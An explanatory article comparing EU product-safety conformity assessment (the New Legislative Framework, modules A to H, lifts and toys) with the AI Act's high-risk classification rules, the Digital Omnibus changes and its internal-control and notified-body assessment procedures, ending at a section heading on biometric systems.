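# Mandatory AI Impact Assessments and Audits Compared with Product-Safety Conformity Assessment

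## How products are assessed before sale

Several governments now require companies and public bodies to assess artificial intelligence (AI) systems before selling or using them, or at intervals during use. The broadest of these regimes is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which came into force in August 2024. It is based on the method the EU already uses to regulate lifts, toys, machinery and medical devices. Legislators elsewhere have drawn on other models, including the impact studies used in environmental and data-protection law.

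### The basic terms

Conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process, service, person or organisation meets specified requirements. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, take this definition from a 2008 EU regulation. It covers both a laboratory crushing a helmet and an inspector reading a wiring diagram. Someone must write down the requirements beforehand, because otherwise the assessor has nothing to compare the product with.

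In a first-party assessment, the manufacturer checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the buyer or someone acting for the buyer checks it, as when a supermarket chain sends inspectors to a supplier's factory. In a third-party assessment, a body independent of both checks it. EU law also allows a hybrid, the accredited in-house body. This is a separate department of the manufacturer whose competence and impartiality a national accreditation body has confirmed, and whose staff may not take part in designing, making or supplying the products they test.

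An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a reported finding. Any of the three parties can carry one out. Certification is narrower because it requires a third party to examine something and then attest in writing that it meets the requirements. Many certificates rest on an audit, but plenty of audits end with only a report. Accreditation applies to the assessors. A national accreditation body formally confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. Each EU country has one such body. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for the German one, describe these bodies as non-profit public authorities.

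An impact assessment is a structured study of how a system's use may affect people, usually carried out by the organisation that uses the system. The best-known older example is the environmental impact assessment, in which a developer who wants to build a motorway describes the likely damage and ways to reduce it, and can often still build the motorway. A conformity assessment has a pass mark, at least in principle, while an impact assessment usually does not, although the two can produce files that look similar.

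### The New Legislative Framework

Most EU product-safety laws follow a common template, the New Legislative Framework (NLF). The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) dates it to two acts adopted on the same day in 2008. Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 sets out the rules on accreditation and market surveillance. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) provides model clauses for legislators to copy into each sectoral law, with blanks for details such as how many years a manufacturer must keep its files. These clauses impose duties on manufacturers only once a sectoral law adopts them, and legislators may depart from them where they can justify doing so. They have done this for medical devices, whose assessment procedures are in the annexes to the sector's own regulations.

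The framework works in five steps.

First, legislators write essential requirements into law as results to be achieved. For example, a lift car must not fall freely when the power or a component fails. The European Parliament and Council wanted these requirements to be precise enough to create binding duties and to let somebody assess a product against them even where no technical standard exists.

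Standards bodies supply the technical detail. The European Commission requests a harmonised standard from a European standardisation body and later publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means it counts as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. For example, the European lift standard EN 81-20 makes the requirement to prevent free fall measurable by specifying that the governor that triggers the emergency brake must trip at no less than 115 per cent of the lift's rated speed. Standards are voluntary, but a maker who prefers another solution has to explain in its own file how that solution meets the essential requirement. A member state that finds a standard inadequate can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

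The weak point of this second step is that standards take a long time to develop. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission puts the average at six years and hopes that the changes it proposed in October 2026 will cut this to four.

Third, the manufacturer compiles the technical documentation and follows the assessment procedure that the sectoral law prescribes. The documentation describes the product and includes drawings, a risk analysis, the standards applied, and the results of calculations and tests. The manufacturer can carry out some procedures alone, but others require a notified body, which is an assessment body that an EU country has designated to carry out third-party assessments under that law. The manufacturer remains responsible for the assessment in both cases. The European Parliament and Council reasoned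 that whoever designs and makes a product knows it in detail and is therefore best placed to carry out the whole procedure, although this closeness to the product is also the usual argument for adding an outside assessment.

Fourth, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the product's compliance, and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement, and no authority awards it. If a notified body took part in controlling production, its identification number follows the letters. If the body examined only the design, the marking has no number, just as on a product that no outside body examined. Importers must make sure that the manufacturer has carried out the right procedure before they bring goods into the EU, and distributors must check that the marking and accompanying documents are present.

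Fifth, national authorities check products already on sale, which EU law calls market surveillance. An authority with sufficient reason to believe that a product is dangerous evaluates it, and can order the maker to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the maker fails to act, the authority can ban the product from its national market and must tell the Commission and the other member states. Unless one of them objects within a set period, the ban stands and the other member states must restrict the product too. The authority must also report whether the fault lay in the product or in the harmonised standard, so that a bad standard can go back to the body that wrote it. Authorities can also act against a product that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, or against one whose only fault is in its paperwork, such as a missing declaration.

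How much of this happens in practice depends on how often authorities check. According to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026), national authorities jointly checked nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products in 2026, and more than four in ten lacked key details. The authorities were applying the EU's general rules for consumer products, not one of the CE-marking laws, and they checked the information in each listing, such as the name of a responsible person in the EU. The figure therefore measures missing information, not the share of products that were dangerous.

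The framework is under revision. The Commission consulted the public from November 2025 to February 2026, and the European Parliament (2026) expected a legislative proposal in the third quarter of that year. *European Product Act*, a notice from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes a package that also covers the rules on market surveillance and standardisation. On 5 October 2026 the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, still treated the reform of the NLF as forthcoming. It called for an EU product compliance agency because countries that share the same product rules differ considerably in how they apply and enforce them. Any new assessment procedures would take time to reach manufacturers because, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, legislators would first have to write them into each sectoral law.

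### The assessment procedures, modules A to H

Product laws differ most in the third step, the assessment procedure. The European Parliament and Council set out eight standard procedures, called modules A to H, for legislators to choose from. Some modules cover both a product's design and its production, and legislators combine those that cover only one.

| Module | Stage covered | Who checks | Does a notified body audit the quality management system? |
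|---|---|---|---|
| A. Internal production control | Design and production | Maker | No |
| B. Type examination | Design | Notified body | No |
| C. Conformity to type | Production | Maker | No |
| D. Production quality assurance | Production | Maker, under an approved quality system | Yes, for production and final testing |
| E. Product quality assurance | Production | Maker, under an approved quality system | Yes, for final testing only |
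| F. Product verification | Production | Notified body, on every item or a sample | No |
| G. Unit verification | Design and production | Notified body, on the single item | No |
| H. Full quality assurance | Design and production | Maker, under an approved quality system | Yes, from design to final testing |

Eight variants bring the total to sixteen. A1 and C1 add tests on every item, and A2 and C2 add checks at random intervals. In all four, the maker can choose an accredited in-house body or a notified body. D1, E1 and F1 resemble D, E and F but do not require a type examination first. H1 adds an examination of the design to the audit of the quality system.

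Module B, type examination, suits goods that a factory makes in identical copies. The manufacturer applies to one notified body and must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another. The notified body examines the documentation, a specimen, or the documentation together with specimens of the critical parts, and issues a certificate for the type if it is satisfied. If it refuses, it must give the applicant detailed reasons and inform the other notified bodies. The certificate covers only the type as examined, so the manufacturer must report any modification that may affect compliance and obtain an addition to the certificate. The notified body must follow the state of the art and judge whether technical progress has made the approved design outdated.

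Someone must then ensure that the products manufactured match the approved type. Under Module C, the manufacturer does this alone. Under Module F, a notified body tests every item, or tests a random sample from each production lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot on the result. Module D checks products indirectly, through the manufacturer's quality management system (QMS), the documented policies and procedures by which a company designs, tests, monitors and corrects its products. A team of auditors, at least one of whom must have experience with the technology, visits the premises and decides whether the system is good enough to keep products in line with the approved type. Periodic audits follow, and the notified body may also visit unannounced and test products.

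Module H extends this approach to design. The manufacturer submits documentation for one model of each category it intends to make, and the notified body approves the quality system used for all of them. This saves a company with many models a great deal of time. Module H does not require the notified body to examine each design, but Module H1 does. Jacobs and colleagues note that the AI Act's third-party procedure largely mirrors H1. They consider it necessary to both audit the organisation and examine the AI system, because a single inspection proves little about a system whose behaviour changes, and an audit of the organisation alone leaves the system untested.

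Legislators are supposed to choose modules in proportion to the risk. Where they require a third party, they should consider the manufacturer's need to choose between an audit of its quality system and a check of the product. Protective equipment is the clearest example of this grading. Category I covers sunglasses and other protection against minimal risks, and the manufacturer uses Module A. Category II equipment needs a type examination, followed by the manufacturer's own production control. Category III equipment, which includes harnesses against falls from a height, needs a type examination and either random product checks or an audit of the production system. Jacobs and colleagues, who mapped the product laws that the AI Act refers to, found that each of the eight modules is available for at least some products.

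### A lift and a toy

Under the EU's 2014 lifts directive, a firm that installs a standard passenger lift in a block of flats has the responsibility that a manufacturer has for other goods. It can choose among eight assessment routes, according to the mapping by Jacobs and colleagues. Six of them combine a check of the design with a check of the finished installation. The design check is either type examination of a model lift or an approved H1-type quality system, and the installation check is either a final inspection or an audited quality system under Module D or E. The other two routes are unit verification, for a one-off lift, and the full H1 procedure.

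Suppose the firm takes the most traditional route, type examination followed by final inspection. Its engineers design a model lift to EN 81-20 and assemble the technical documentation. A notified body studies the file, examines a specimen and issues the certificate. The firm can now sell that model in many buildings, but each installed lift still needs its own final inspection. A notified body runs the lift empty and at full load, tests the safety devices, including their response to a loss of power, and then loads the car to 1.25 times its rated capacity and checks for damage. The installer can then sign the declaration and fix the CE marking inside the car, with the notified body's number beside it. It keeps the paperwork for ten years. EU countries set their own rules for regular inspections during the lift's working life.

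Toys go through a simpler procedure. Under the 2009 toy directive, a maker that fully applies the relevant harmonised standards uses Module A. It tests the toy or pays a laboratory to do so, writes up the file, signs and starts selling. If the standards do not cover the toy, or the maker has departed from them, a notified body must carry out a type examination, and the maker then follows Module C. The content of a standard thus determines whether anyone outside the company must examine the toy before it is sold. Some machinery, boats and radio equipment are assessed in the same way, as are biometric systems under the AI Act.

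EU assessment rules are near their strictest for lifts and near their most lenient for toys, but no government office approves even a lift before it is sold. The notified body that assesses the lift is usually a private company under contract to the installer. Scholars have repeatedly criticised this arrangement in the case of AI.

### Government approval, and self-certification with recalls

Aircraft are assessed more strictly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in the EU must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate and agrees with the agency on which airworthiness rules apply. If the existing rules do not cover a new feature, the agency writes special conditions for that design. The manufacturer then demonstrates compliance with each rule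 through analyses, ground tests and flight tests, and the agency decides whether to accept the demonstration. The factory and each individual aircraft need further approvals. However, the FAA leaves much of the detailed checking to engineers employed by the manufacturer, so the government's role is smaller than these steps suggest.

High-risk medical devices in the United States need a similar permission. Before a company can sell a new type of replacement heart valve, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must grant premarket approval. The company must present valid scientific evidence, normally including clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. FDA staff review the evidence and can inspect the factory. Only a small share of devices goes through this procedure. For most medium-risk devices, the maker instead shows that its product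 is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, a route known as 510(k) after a section of the statute. In Europe, the same heart valve may be sold with a certificate from a notified body.

American cars are at the other extreme. Under a 1966 statute, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues federal safety standards for features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but it does not approve new models. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets every applicable standard, labels it as compliant, and sells it. NHTSA buys cars from dealers for laboratory testing and investigates patterns in complaints and accidents. When a vehicle breaches a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify the owners and repair it free of charge, and the agency can order a recall if the manufacturer will not start one. A car that meets every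 standard can still have a defect that calls for a recall, much as EU authorities can act against a compliant but dangerous product.

Under government approval, the agency has to find faults before the first sale, so it needs staff who can follow the manufacturer's engineering, and the manufacturer has to wait for them. Under self-certification, the product reaches buyers sooner, but the agency has to find faults in vehicles already on the road. That requires accident data, money for testing and the power to force repairs, and some people may be hurt before the agency notices a pattern. Self-certification also depends heavily on tests that anyone can repeat. The American statute requires vehicle standards to be "stated in objective terms", so that a manufacturer and the agency can run the same crash test and expect the same result. A requirement that humans be able to oversee an AI system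 properly is much harder to state objectively.

The nature of a product does not by itself determine which form of assessment it undergoes. A car needs type approval from a public authority in the EU, but in the US its manufacturer can certify it. The choice depends a good deal on legal history and on how much legislators trust manufacturers, outside assessors and their own agencies.

### The main kinds of AI requirement

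AI legislation draws on all of this unevenly, through four main kinds of requirement. The first is conformity assessment, which is the core of the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places the Act within the New Legislative Framework, the EU's framework for product safety. The second is impact assessment, which falls mostly on organisations that use AI, especially public authorities. The third is the outcome audit, which examines how a system affects people once it is in use, for instance whether a hiring tool selects men more often than women. The fourth is a set of duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The AI Act puts these duties in a separate chapter and imposes heavier ones for models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup>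 computing operations to train or that the Commission has designated.

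## Which AI systems must be assessed

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and requires conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so providers can sell most other systems without any prior assessment. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already requires a third party to assess, or if its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (8 July 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products, and changed the criteria for products.

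The provider classifies its own system, and market surveillance authorities can dispute the result. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives worked examples. The guidelines are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. The Commission published the draft seven weeks before the Digital Omnibus, so parts of it explain wording that has since changed.

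### AI in regulated products

Article 6(1) covers an AI system only if it meets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product that falls under one of the laws in Annex I, or must itself be such a product. That law must also require a third-party assessment of the product. Annex I includes laws on lifts, toys, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. Software sold separately as a medical device is itself the product. The same conditions apply whether a system is built in at the factory, added later by an update, or run remotely.

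A component can qualify as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure may endanger them, regardless of its intended purpose. A camera system that stops an industrial robot when somebody steps into its work area meets the first criterion. For the second, the European Commission gives the example of an AI system that times the closing of lift doors. The provider may only want to move passengers faster, but a fault could injure someone. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and advertising show the intended purpose. To judge the consequences of a failure, an authority has to examine the system's architecture and the ways it can break down.

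The danger must be more than theoretical. Serious psychological harm counts, but higher bills and inconvenience do not. An AI system that picks songs for a connected toy is therefore not a safety component. It is harder to say whether the AI system in a toy that holds conversations with a child is one.

A household gas boiler with AI software that adjusts combustion to save fuel is a borderline case. Saving fuel is not a safety purpose, but the Commission would treat the software as a safety component if a fault in it could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. The answer therefore depends on the rest of the boiler, and might change if there is an independent cut-off that works whatever the software does. The third-party condition is easier to apply, because a notified body has to assess every gas appliance, according to the mapping by Jacobs and colleagues. If a fault could create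 these dangers, the fuel-saving software is therefore high-risk. Software that only learns when the family is at home and sets the heating timetable is not high-risk, since the worst outcome is a cold house or a larger bill.

The Digital Omnibus does not change the boiler's status. The old definition of a safety component did not explain the term "safety function", and legislators feared that it would make too many systems high-risk. The new text links a safety function to the intended purpose of preventing or reducing risks. Article 6(1a) adds that AI is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

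The new wording is narrower on paper, but the Commission had already interpreted the old wording in much the same way in its draft, so providers mainly gain certainty. The definition still covers failures that endanger property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety, so it is unclear whether a convenience feature is covered if its failure could damage a building without hurting anyone.

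Article 6(1c) narrows the third-party condition. A requirement to use a notified body no longer counts if it exists only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, mainly the protection of radio frequencies. For example, under the Radio Equipment Directive, the maker of a smart thermostat, which contains a radio, can always assess product safety itself, but needs a notified body for the use of radio spectrum if it has not fully applied harmonised standards. An AI system in that thermostat will now probably fall outside the high-risk category, even if it has a safety purpose.

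Harmonised standards caused a further dispute. Toy makers that fully apply them do not need a notified body, so on a literal reading the AI in their toys is not high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues rejected that reading because it would leave Article 43's special rule for makers of high-risk products who use this option with nothing to apply to. The European Commission agreed, citing a recital in the EU's 2025 toy regulation. The Digital Omnibus now provides that classification as high-risk does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, which makes sense only if such products can be high-risk. A toy can therefore contain a high-risk AI system that no outside body has examined, if its maker has applied harmonised standards for both the toy rules and the AI requirements.

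### The uses listed in Annex III

Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The Act names particular uses within each area. Under employment, it lists systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or help decide on promotion and dismissal. The uses listed under essential services include credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and decisions on public benefits. Many of these uses threaten people's rights more than their physical safety, and product law had no risk classes for them.

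Whether a system falls within the list depends on the provider's intended purpose. This test is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which can rank job applicants as well as draft letters. Under the European Commission's strict reading, the intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the company's own advertisements show a recruiter using the system to rank candidates.

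If the provider has properly excluded such uses but an employer still sets up the assistant to rank applicants, Article 25 makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would normally have to give the employer documentation and technical access, but under the Digital Omnibus it is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

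Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions, and has one of four limited roles. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate, for example, their performance, health or behaviour.

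Software that only copies names, dates and qualifications from job applicants' CVs into a table performs a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. If the software scores each applicant's suitability, it profiles them and is high-risk. A program that sorts the table by years of relevant experience is harder to classify. If the program determines which experience is relevant, it is already evaluating applicants. Its sort order then determines the shortlist when a recruiter reads only the first twenty rows. A cautious provider would treat this program as high-risk.

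A provider also cannot easily avoid the high-risk category by dividing an application into small steps. Freshfields reads the draft guidelines as excluding a component only if it is genuinely separable, does only procedural or preparatory work, and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. The same approach applies to AI agents that work together.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before sale, show it to authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus removed the summary of the provider's grounds from the registration form. Outsiders can still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but they usually need an authority to find out whether the reasoning is sound.

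The Commission must review the Annex III list every year. It can add uses through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The product route is less flexible because it covers new kinds of product only when legislators widen an existing product law or add another law to Annex I.

### New dates and the change for machinery

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products a year later. The European Union's legislators moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

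The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly after it. This exemption covers a type and model, not just the individual units already sold, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies afterwards without an assessment. For software that is updated every few weeks, the exemption's value depends on what authorities regard as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

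How the AI Act applies to a product also depends on which section of Annex I lists the law covering that product. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk systems in products under Section A, which covers lifts, toys, medical devices and most other goods with CE marking. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and some other products that have their own approval systems. The Act's classification rule applies to these products too, but its main requirements bind manufacturers only after the EU has added them to the law for that sector.

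The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Legislators wanted to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the 2023 Machinery Regulation, so they instructed the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to obtain a presumption of conformity. Legislators asked for a "consistent" level of protection, so robots and presses should not end up with weaker rules, but that depends on how the Commission words the additions.

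| Example | Route | Law containing the AI requirements | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Annex III | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Fuel-saving AI in a gas boiler, if a fault could cause a fire | Annex I, Section A | AI Act, alongside the gas appliance rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Camera system that stops an industrial robot | Annex I, Section B | Machinery Regulation, after the Commission amends it | By 2 August 2028 |
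| Lane assistance in a car | Annex I, Section B | Vehicle legislation, after amendment | None fixed |

The robot and the car are high-risk only if their own laws also require third-party assessment or its equivalent.

### Risk classes borrowed from product law

Under the product route, AI inside a product is high-risk only if the relevant product law requires outside assessment of that product. Jacobs and colleagues object that legislators drew most of these lines without considering AI. If a manufacturer may assess a product alone, the AI inside it is not high-risk, even when it makes the product more dangerous. Recital 64 of the AI Act itself acknowledges that sectoral law does not deal with risks specific to AI. The TÜV-Verband raised the problem in 2021, but its members sell third-party assessments and would gain if more systems needed them.

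In equipment for explosive atmospheres, whether an AI safety component is high-risk depends on how the equipment must be assessed. An AI system that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown is plainly a safety component. It is high-risk in electrical equipment for places where explosive gas is constantly present, because a notified body must be involved in assessing that equipment. The same system is not high-risk in equipment for places where such gas is rare, because the manufacturer can use Module A, which doesn't require a notified body.

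This makes some sense, because an explosion is less likely where gas is seldom present. But the European Commission's general guidance on product rules reserves Module A for products that are simple as well as low in risk. Adding a machine-learning component can make a product much harder to understand and test without changing the worst injury it could cause, and a class based on the old design does not reflect that added difficulty.

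The Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment where machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" ensures a safety function. Jacobs and colleagues call this a workaround that covers only self-evolving systems. It may not cover a model that the manufacturer trains once and then leaves unchanged.

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III according to their intended purpose and risks. Manufacturers assess most class I devices themselves, but a notified body takes part from class IIa upwards and examines the higher classes more closely. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, so few AI programs for diagnosis fall in class I. Such software moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.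 The AI Act applies the same list of AI requirements to an AI system in class IIa as to one in class III.

Two smartwatches with identical sensors can fall under different rules, depending on how their makers intend the readings to be used. If the maker offers heart-rate readings only to help people train, the software is generally not a medical device. If the maker intends the same readings to warn users of a possible heart-rhythm disorder, the software is a medical device and will usually need assessment by a notified body, in which case its AI is also high-risk.

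Custom-made devices are the hardest case for the risk classes that the AI Act borrows from device law. The Medical Devices Regulation defines them as devices made on a written prescription for one particular patient. The manufacturer can assess such a device without a notified body, even in a high class, unless it is a class III implant. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that guides treatment where a wrong decision could kill the patient. Device law puts this software in its highest class, but the AI Act does not treat it as high-risk because no third party has to assess it. The Act's requirements, such as those on training data and human oversight, then do not apply.

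Jacobs and colleagues want legislators to close this gap urgently. Their example is logically sound, but they do not show how many devices the gap affects. Mass-produced devices adapted to a patient do not legally count as custom-made, and companies usually sell AI software to many customers. Custom-made devices must still meet the safety requirements of device law. The gap may be small today, but it could grow if AI makes it cheap to produce software for a single patient.

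The journal accepted their article in March 2026, before legislators agreed the final amendments in the Digital Omnibus, which have made several of the article's criticisms outdated. The new text supports their reading of the rule on harmonised standards. For Section A products, it adds the assessment of the quality management system that they had found missing. It also keeps the examination of the AI system's technical documentation, which they feared the Commission's proposal would remove. Machinery now has a deadline for its AI requirements. But the classification gap remains, because none of the new paragraphs in Article 6 makes AI high-risk in a product that its manufacturer may assess alone. Article 6(1c) also removes a few more products from the high-risk category.

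The European Union's legislators justified relying on product law mainly as a way to avoid duplication. Otherwise, a boiler manufacturer might have to prepare two files and pay for two rounds of tests, which would be hardest on small firms. In their view, the AI Act should address the problems AI adds, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack, and manufacturers should be able to handle these within their existing risk and quality systems. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it can limit AI Act requirements because a Section A law gives equivalent protection.

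The recitals do not quantify the duplicated work, but the reasoning supports a single procedure for products that are already high-risk. It is much less convincing for the custom-made software, because the AI Act's requirements do not apply to it and so cannot duplicate anything.

### Laws based on consequential decisions

Some American states determine which AI systems to cover by the kinds of decisions the systems affect. Colorado's 2024 AI statute defined a system as high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

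Colorado's definition resembles Annex III more than the product route. It covers a tool that rejects job applicants but not the boiler software, because a boiler fire is not a decision about the owner's access to a service. Both the European exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions and Colorado's "substantial factor" test require someone to establish how far a human decision-maker really relies on the output.

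The two lists differ in a few cases, such as software that screens tenants for private landlords. Housing is on Colorado's list, so software whose score largely determines who gets a flat meets the definition. Annex III has no general entry for private housing. It covers software that evaluates applicants' creditworthiness, but probably not software that ranks them by references and past disputes with landlords.

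## How an AI system is assessed under the EU AI Act

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, a provider must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 43 sets out three procedures. Its current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its own system. Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. If the AI system belongs to a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, the provider follows the procedure in the law on that product, with additions from Annex VII.

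### What the assessor checks

The requirements are the same in all three procedures. Articles 9 to 15 concern the AI system, and Article 17 concerns the company that provides it.

| Article | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level |
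| 10 | Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, with as few errors as possible, and look for biases |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Write a file that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date |
| 12 | Logs | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 13 | Instructions | Tell deployers what the system is for, how accurate it is and what may make it fail |
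| 14 | Human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each, and declare the accuracy in the instructions |
| 17 | QMS | Set down in writing how the company designs, tests, monitors and corrects its systems |

Article 17 lists thirteen elements of the quality management system, from design control and data management to incident reporting and managers' responsibilities. The European standards bodies developed EN 18286 to specify these elements in detail. Small companies can meet some elements in a simplified way. Banks and insurers can rely on the governance rules in financial law for everything except risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

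None of these articles contains a figure like the 115 per cent of rated speed at which a lift's governor must trip. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, but lets the provider choose both. Article 15 only tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Until harmonised standards supply more detail, whoever carries out the assessment must also decide what counts as accurate enough or representative enough.

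### Internal control

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to make three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that how it designed and developed the AI system, and how it monitors the system after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

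The assessment draws on the results of tests that Article 9 requires the provider to run before sale, as the annex prescribes no tests of its own. Unlike product law's rules for accredited in-house bodies, the annex does not require the people who check the system to be separate from those who built it.

At the end of internal control, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, but receives no certificate. Software can carry a digital marking that users can easily reach from the interface. The provider also registers most Annex III systems in the EU database and keeps the declaration, the technical documentation and the QMS documents for ten years in case authorities request them.

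For example, a company might sell software that scores applications for call-centre jobs, using a model trained on past applications and recruiters' decisions about them. Its staff first list the ways the software could harm applicants. The model may have learned to mark down career breaks, which would disadvantage more women than men, or it may misread CVs with an unusual layout. The staff check whether the data covers the kinds of people who will apply, and then set their thresholds. They might decide that the software must agree with a panel of experienced recruiters in 85 per cent of cases, and that its error rates for men and women may differ by at most three percentage points. The Act sets neither number, so a competitor could choose 75 per cent and eight points and follow the same procedure, as long as it could defend those figures as appropriate.

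The company runs the tests, corrects what falls short, and writes instructions that explain how a recruiter can overrule a score. Once it has checked the file against each article, a manager signs the declaration, and the company registers the software and can start selling it without any outside review. Employers receive the instructions, including the accuracy figures. The company must keep the test reports available for authorities, but it does not have to show them to customers or rejected applicants. It can hire an outside auditor, and a large customer may insist on one, but the legal procedure is still internal control, and the auditor's report creates no presumption of conformity.

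### Assessment by a notified body

*Annex VII*, in the European Commission's online edition, sets out a procedure of two applications followed by surveillance. The first application concerns the provider's quality management system (QMS). The provider submits the documents that describe the QMS, the procedures for keeping it effective, a list of the AI systems it covers, and the technical documentation for each. The provider must also declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. The notified body decides whether the QMS satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons.

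In the second application, the provider asks a notified body to assess the technical documentation of the particular system it wants to sell. The assessor starts with the file, but can go further:

- Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
- It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
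- It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must give reasons for the request, and the law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

A notified body that examines a new type of lift usually has a specimen to inspect. Under Annex VII, however, an assessor may look inside an AI model only as a last resort. Assessors can still test for faults that show up in a system's outputs by running it on their own test cases, but without seeing the parameters they can easily miss hidden weaknesses that appear only on rare inputs.

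If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which is valid for up to four years for an Annex III system. The provider can renew it after a reassessment. A refusal must include detailed reasons. If the training data caused the refusal, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body also tells the other notified bodies about refusals, so they will know if a provider brings them a rejected system. As with internal control, the provider signs the declaration of conformity, but here the notified body's number follows the CE marking.

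The notified body begins surveillance once it has approved the QMS. It audits the provider periodically, has access to the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and can retest certified systems. The provider must report planned changes to the QMS and any change to the AI system that could affect its compliance or intended purpose.

Like Module H1, Annex VII combines an audit of the quality system with an examination of each design, followed by periodic audits. Most of the differences stem from the nature of software. Module H1 extends to production and final inspection, because a well-designed product can still be badly made. Annex VII covers design, development and testing, since every copy of a program is the same. It also adds access to data and the rule on retraining, which have no equivalent for lifts. On paper, Annex VII is weaker in one respect, because it provides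 only for periodic audits, while Module H1 also expressly allows unannounced visits.

Jacobs and colleagues particularly emphasize surveillance, in which an auditor returns after the initial assessment. A system that learns from its users' reactions may become more biased over the years, and an inspection before sale cannot detect this. The QMS must include a system for monitoring performance in use, so a returning auditor can check whether the provider collects the data and acts on it. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own QMS once, at the time of the assessment, and no later audit is required.

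### When biometric systems need an outside assessor

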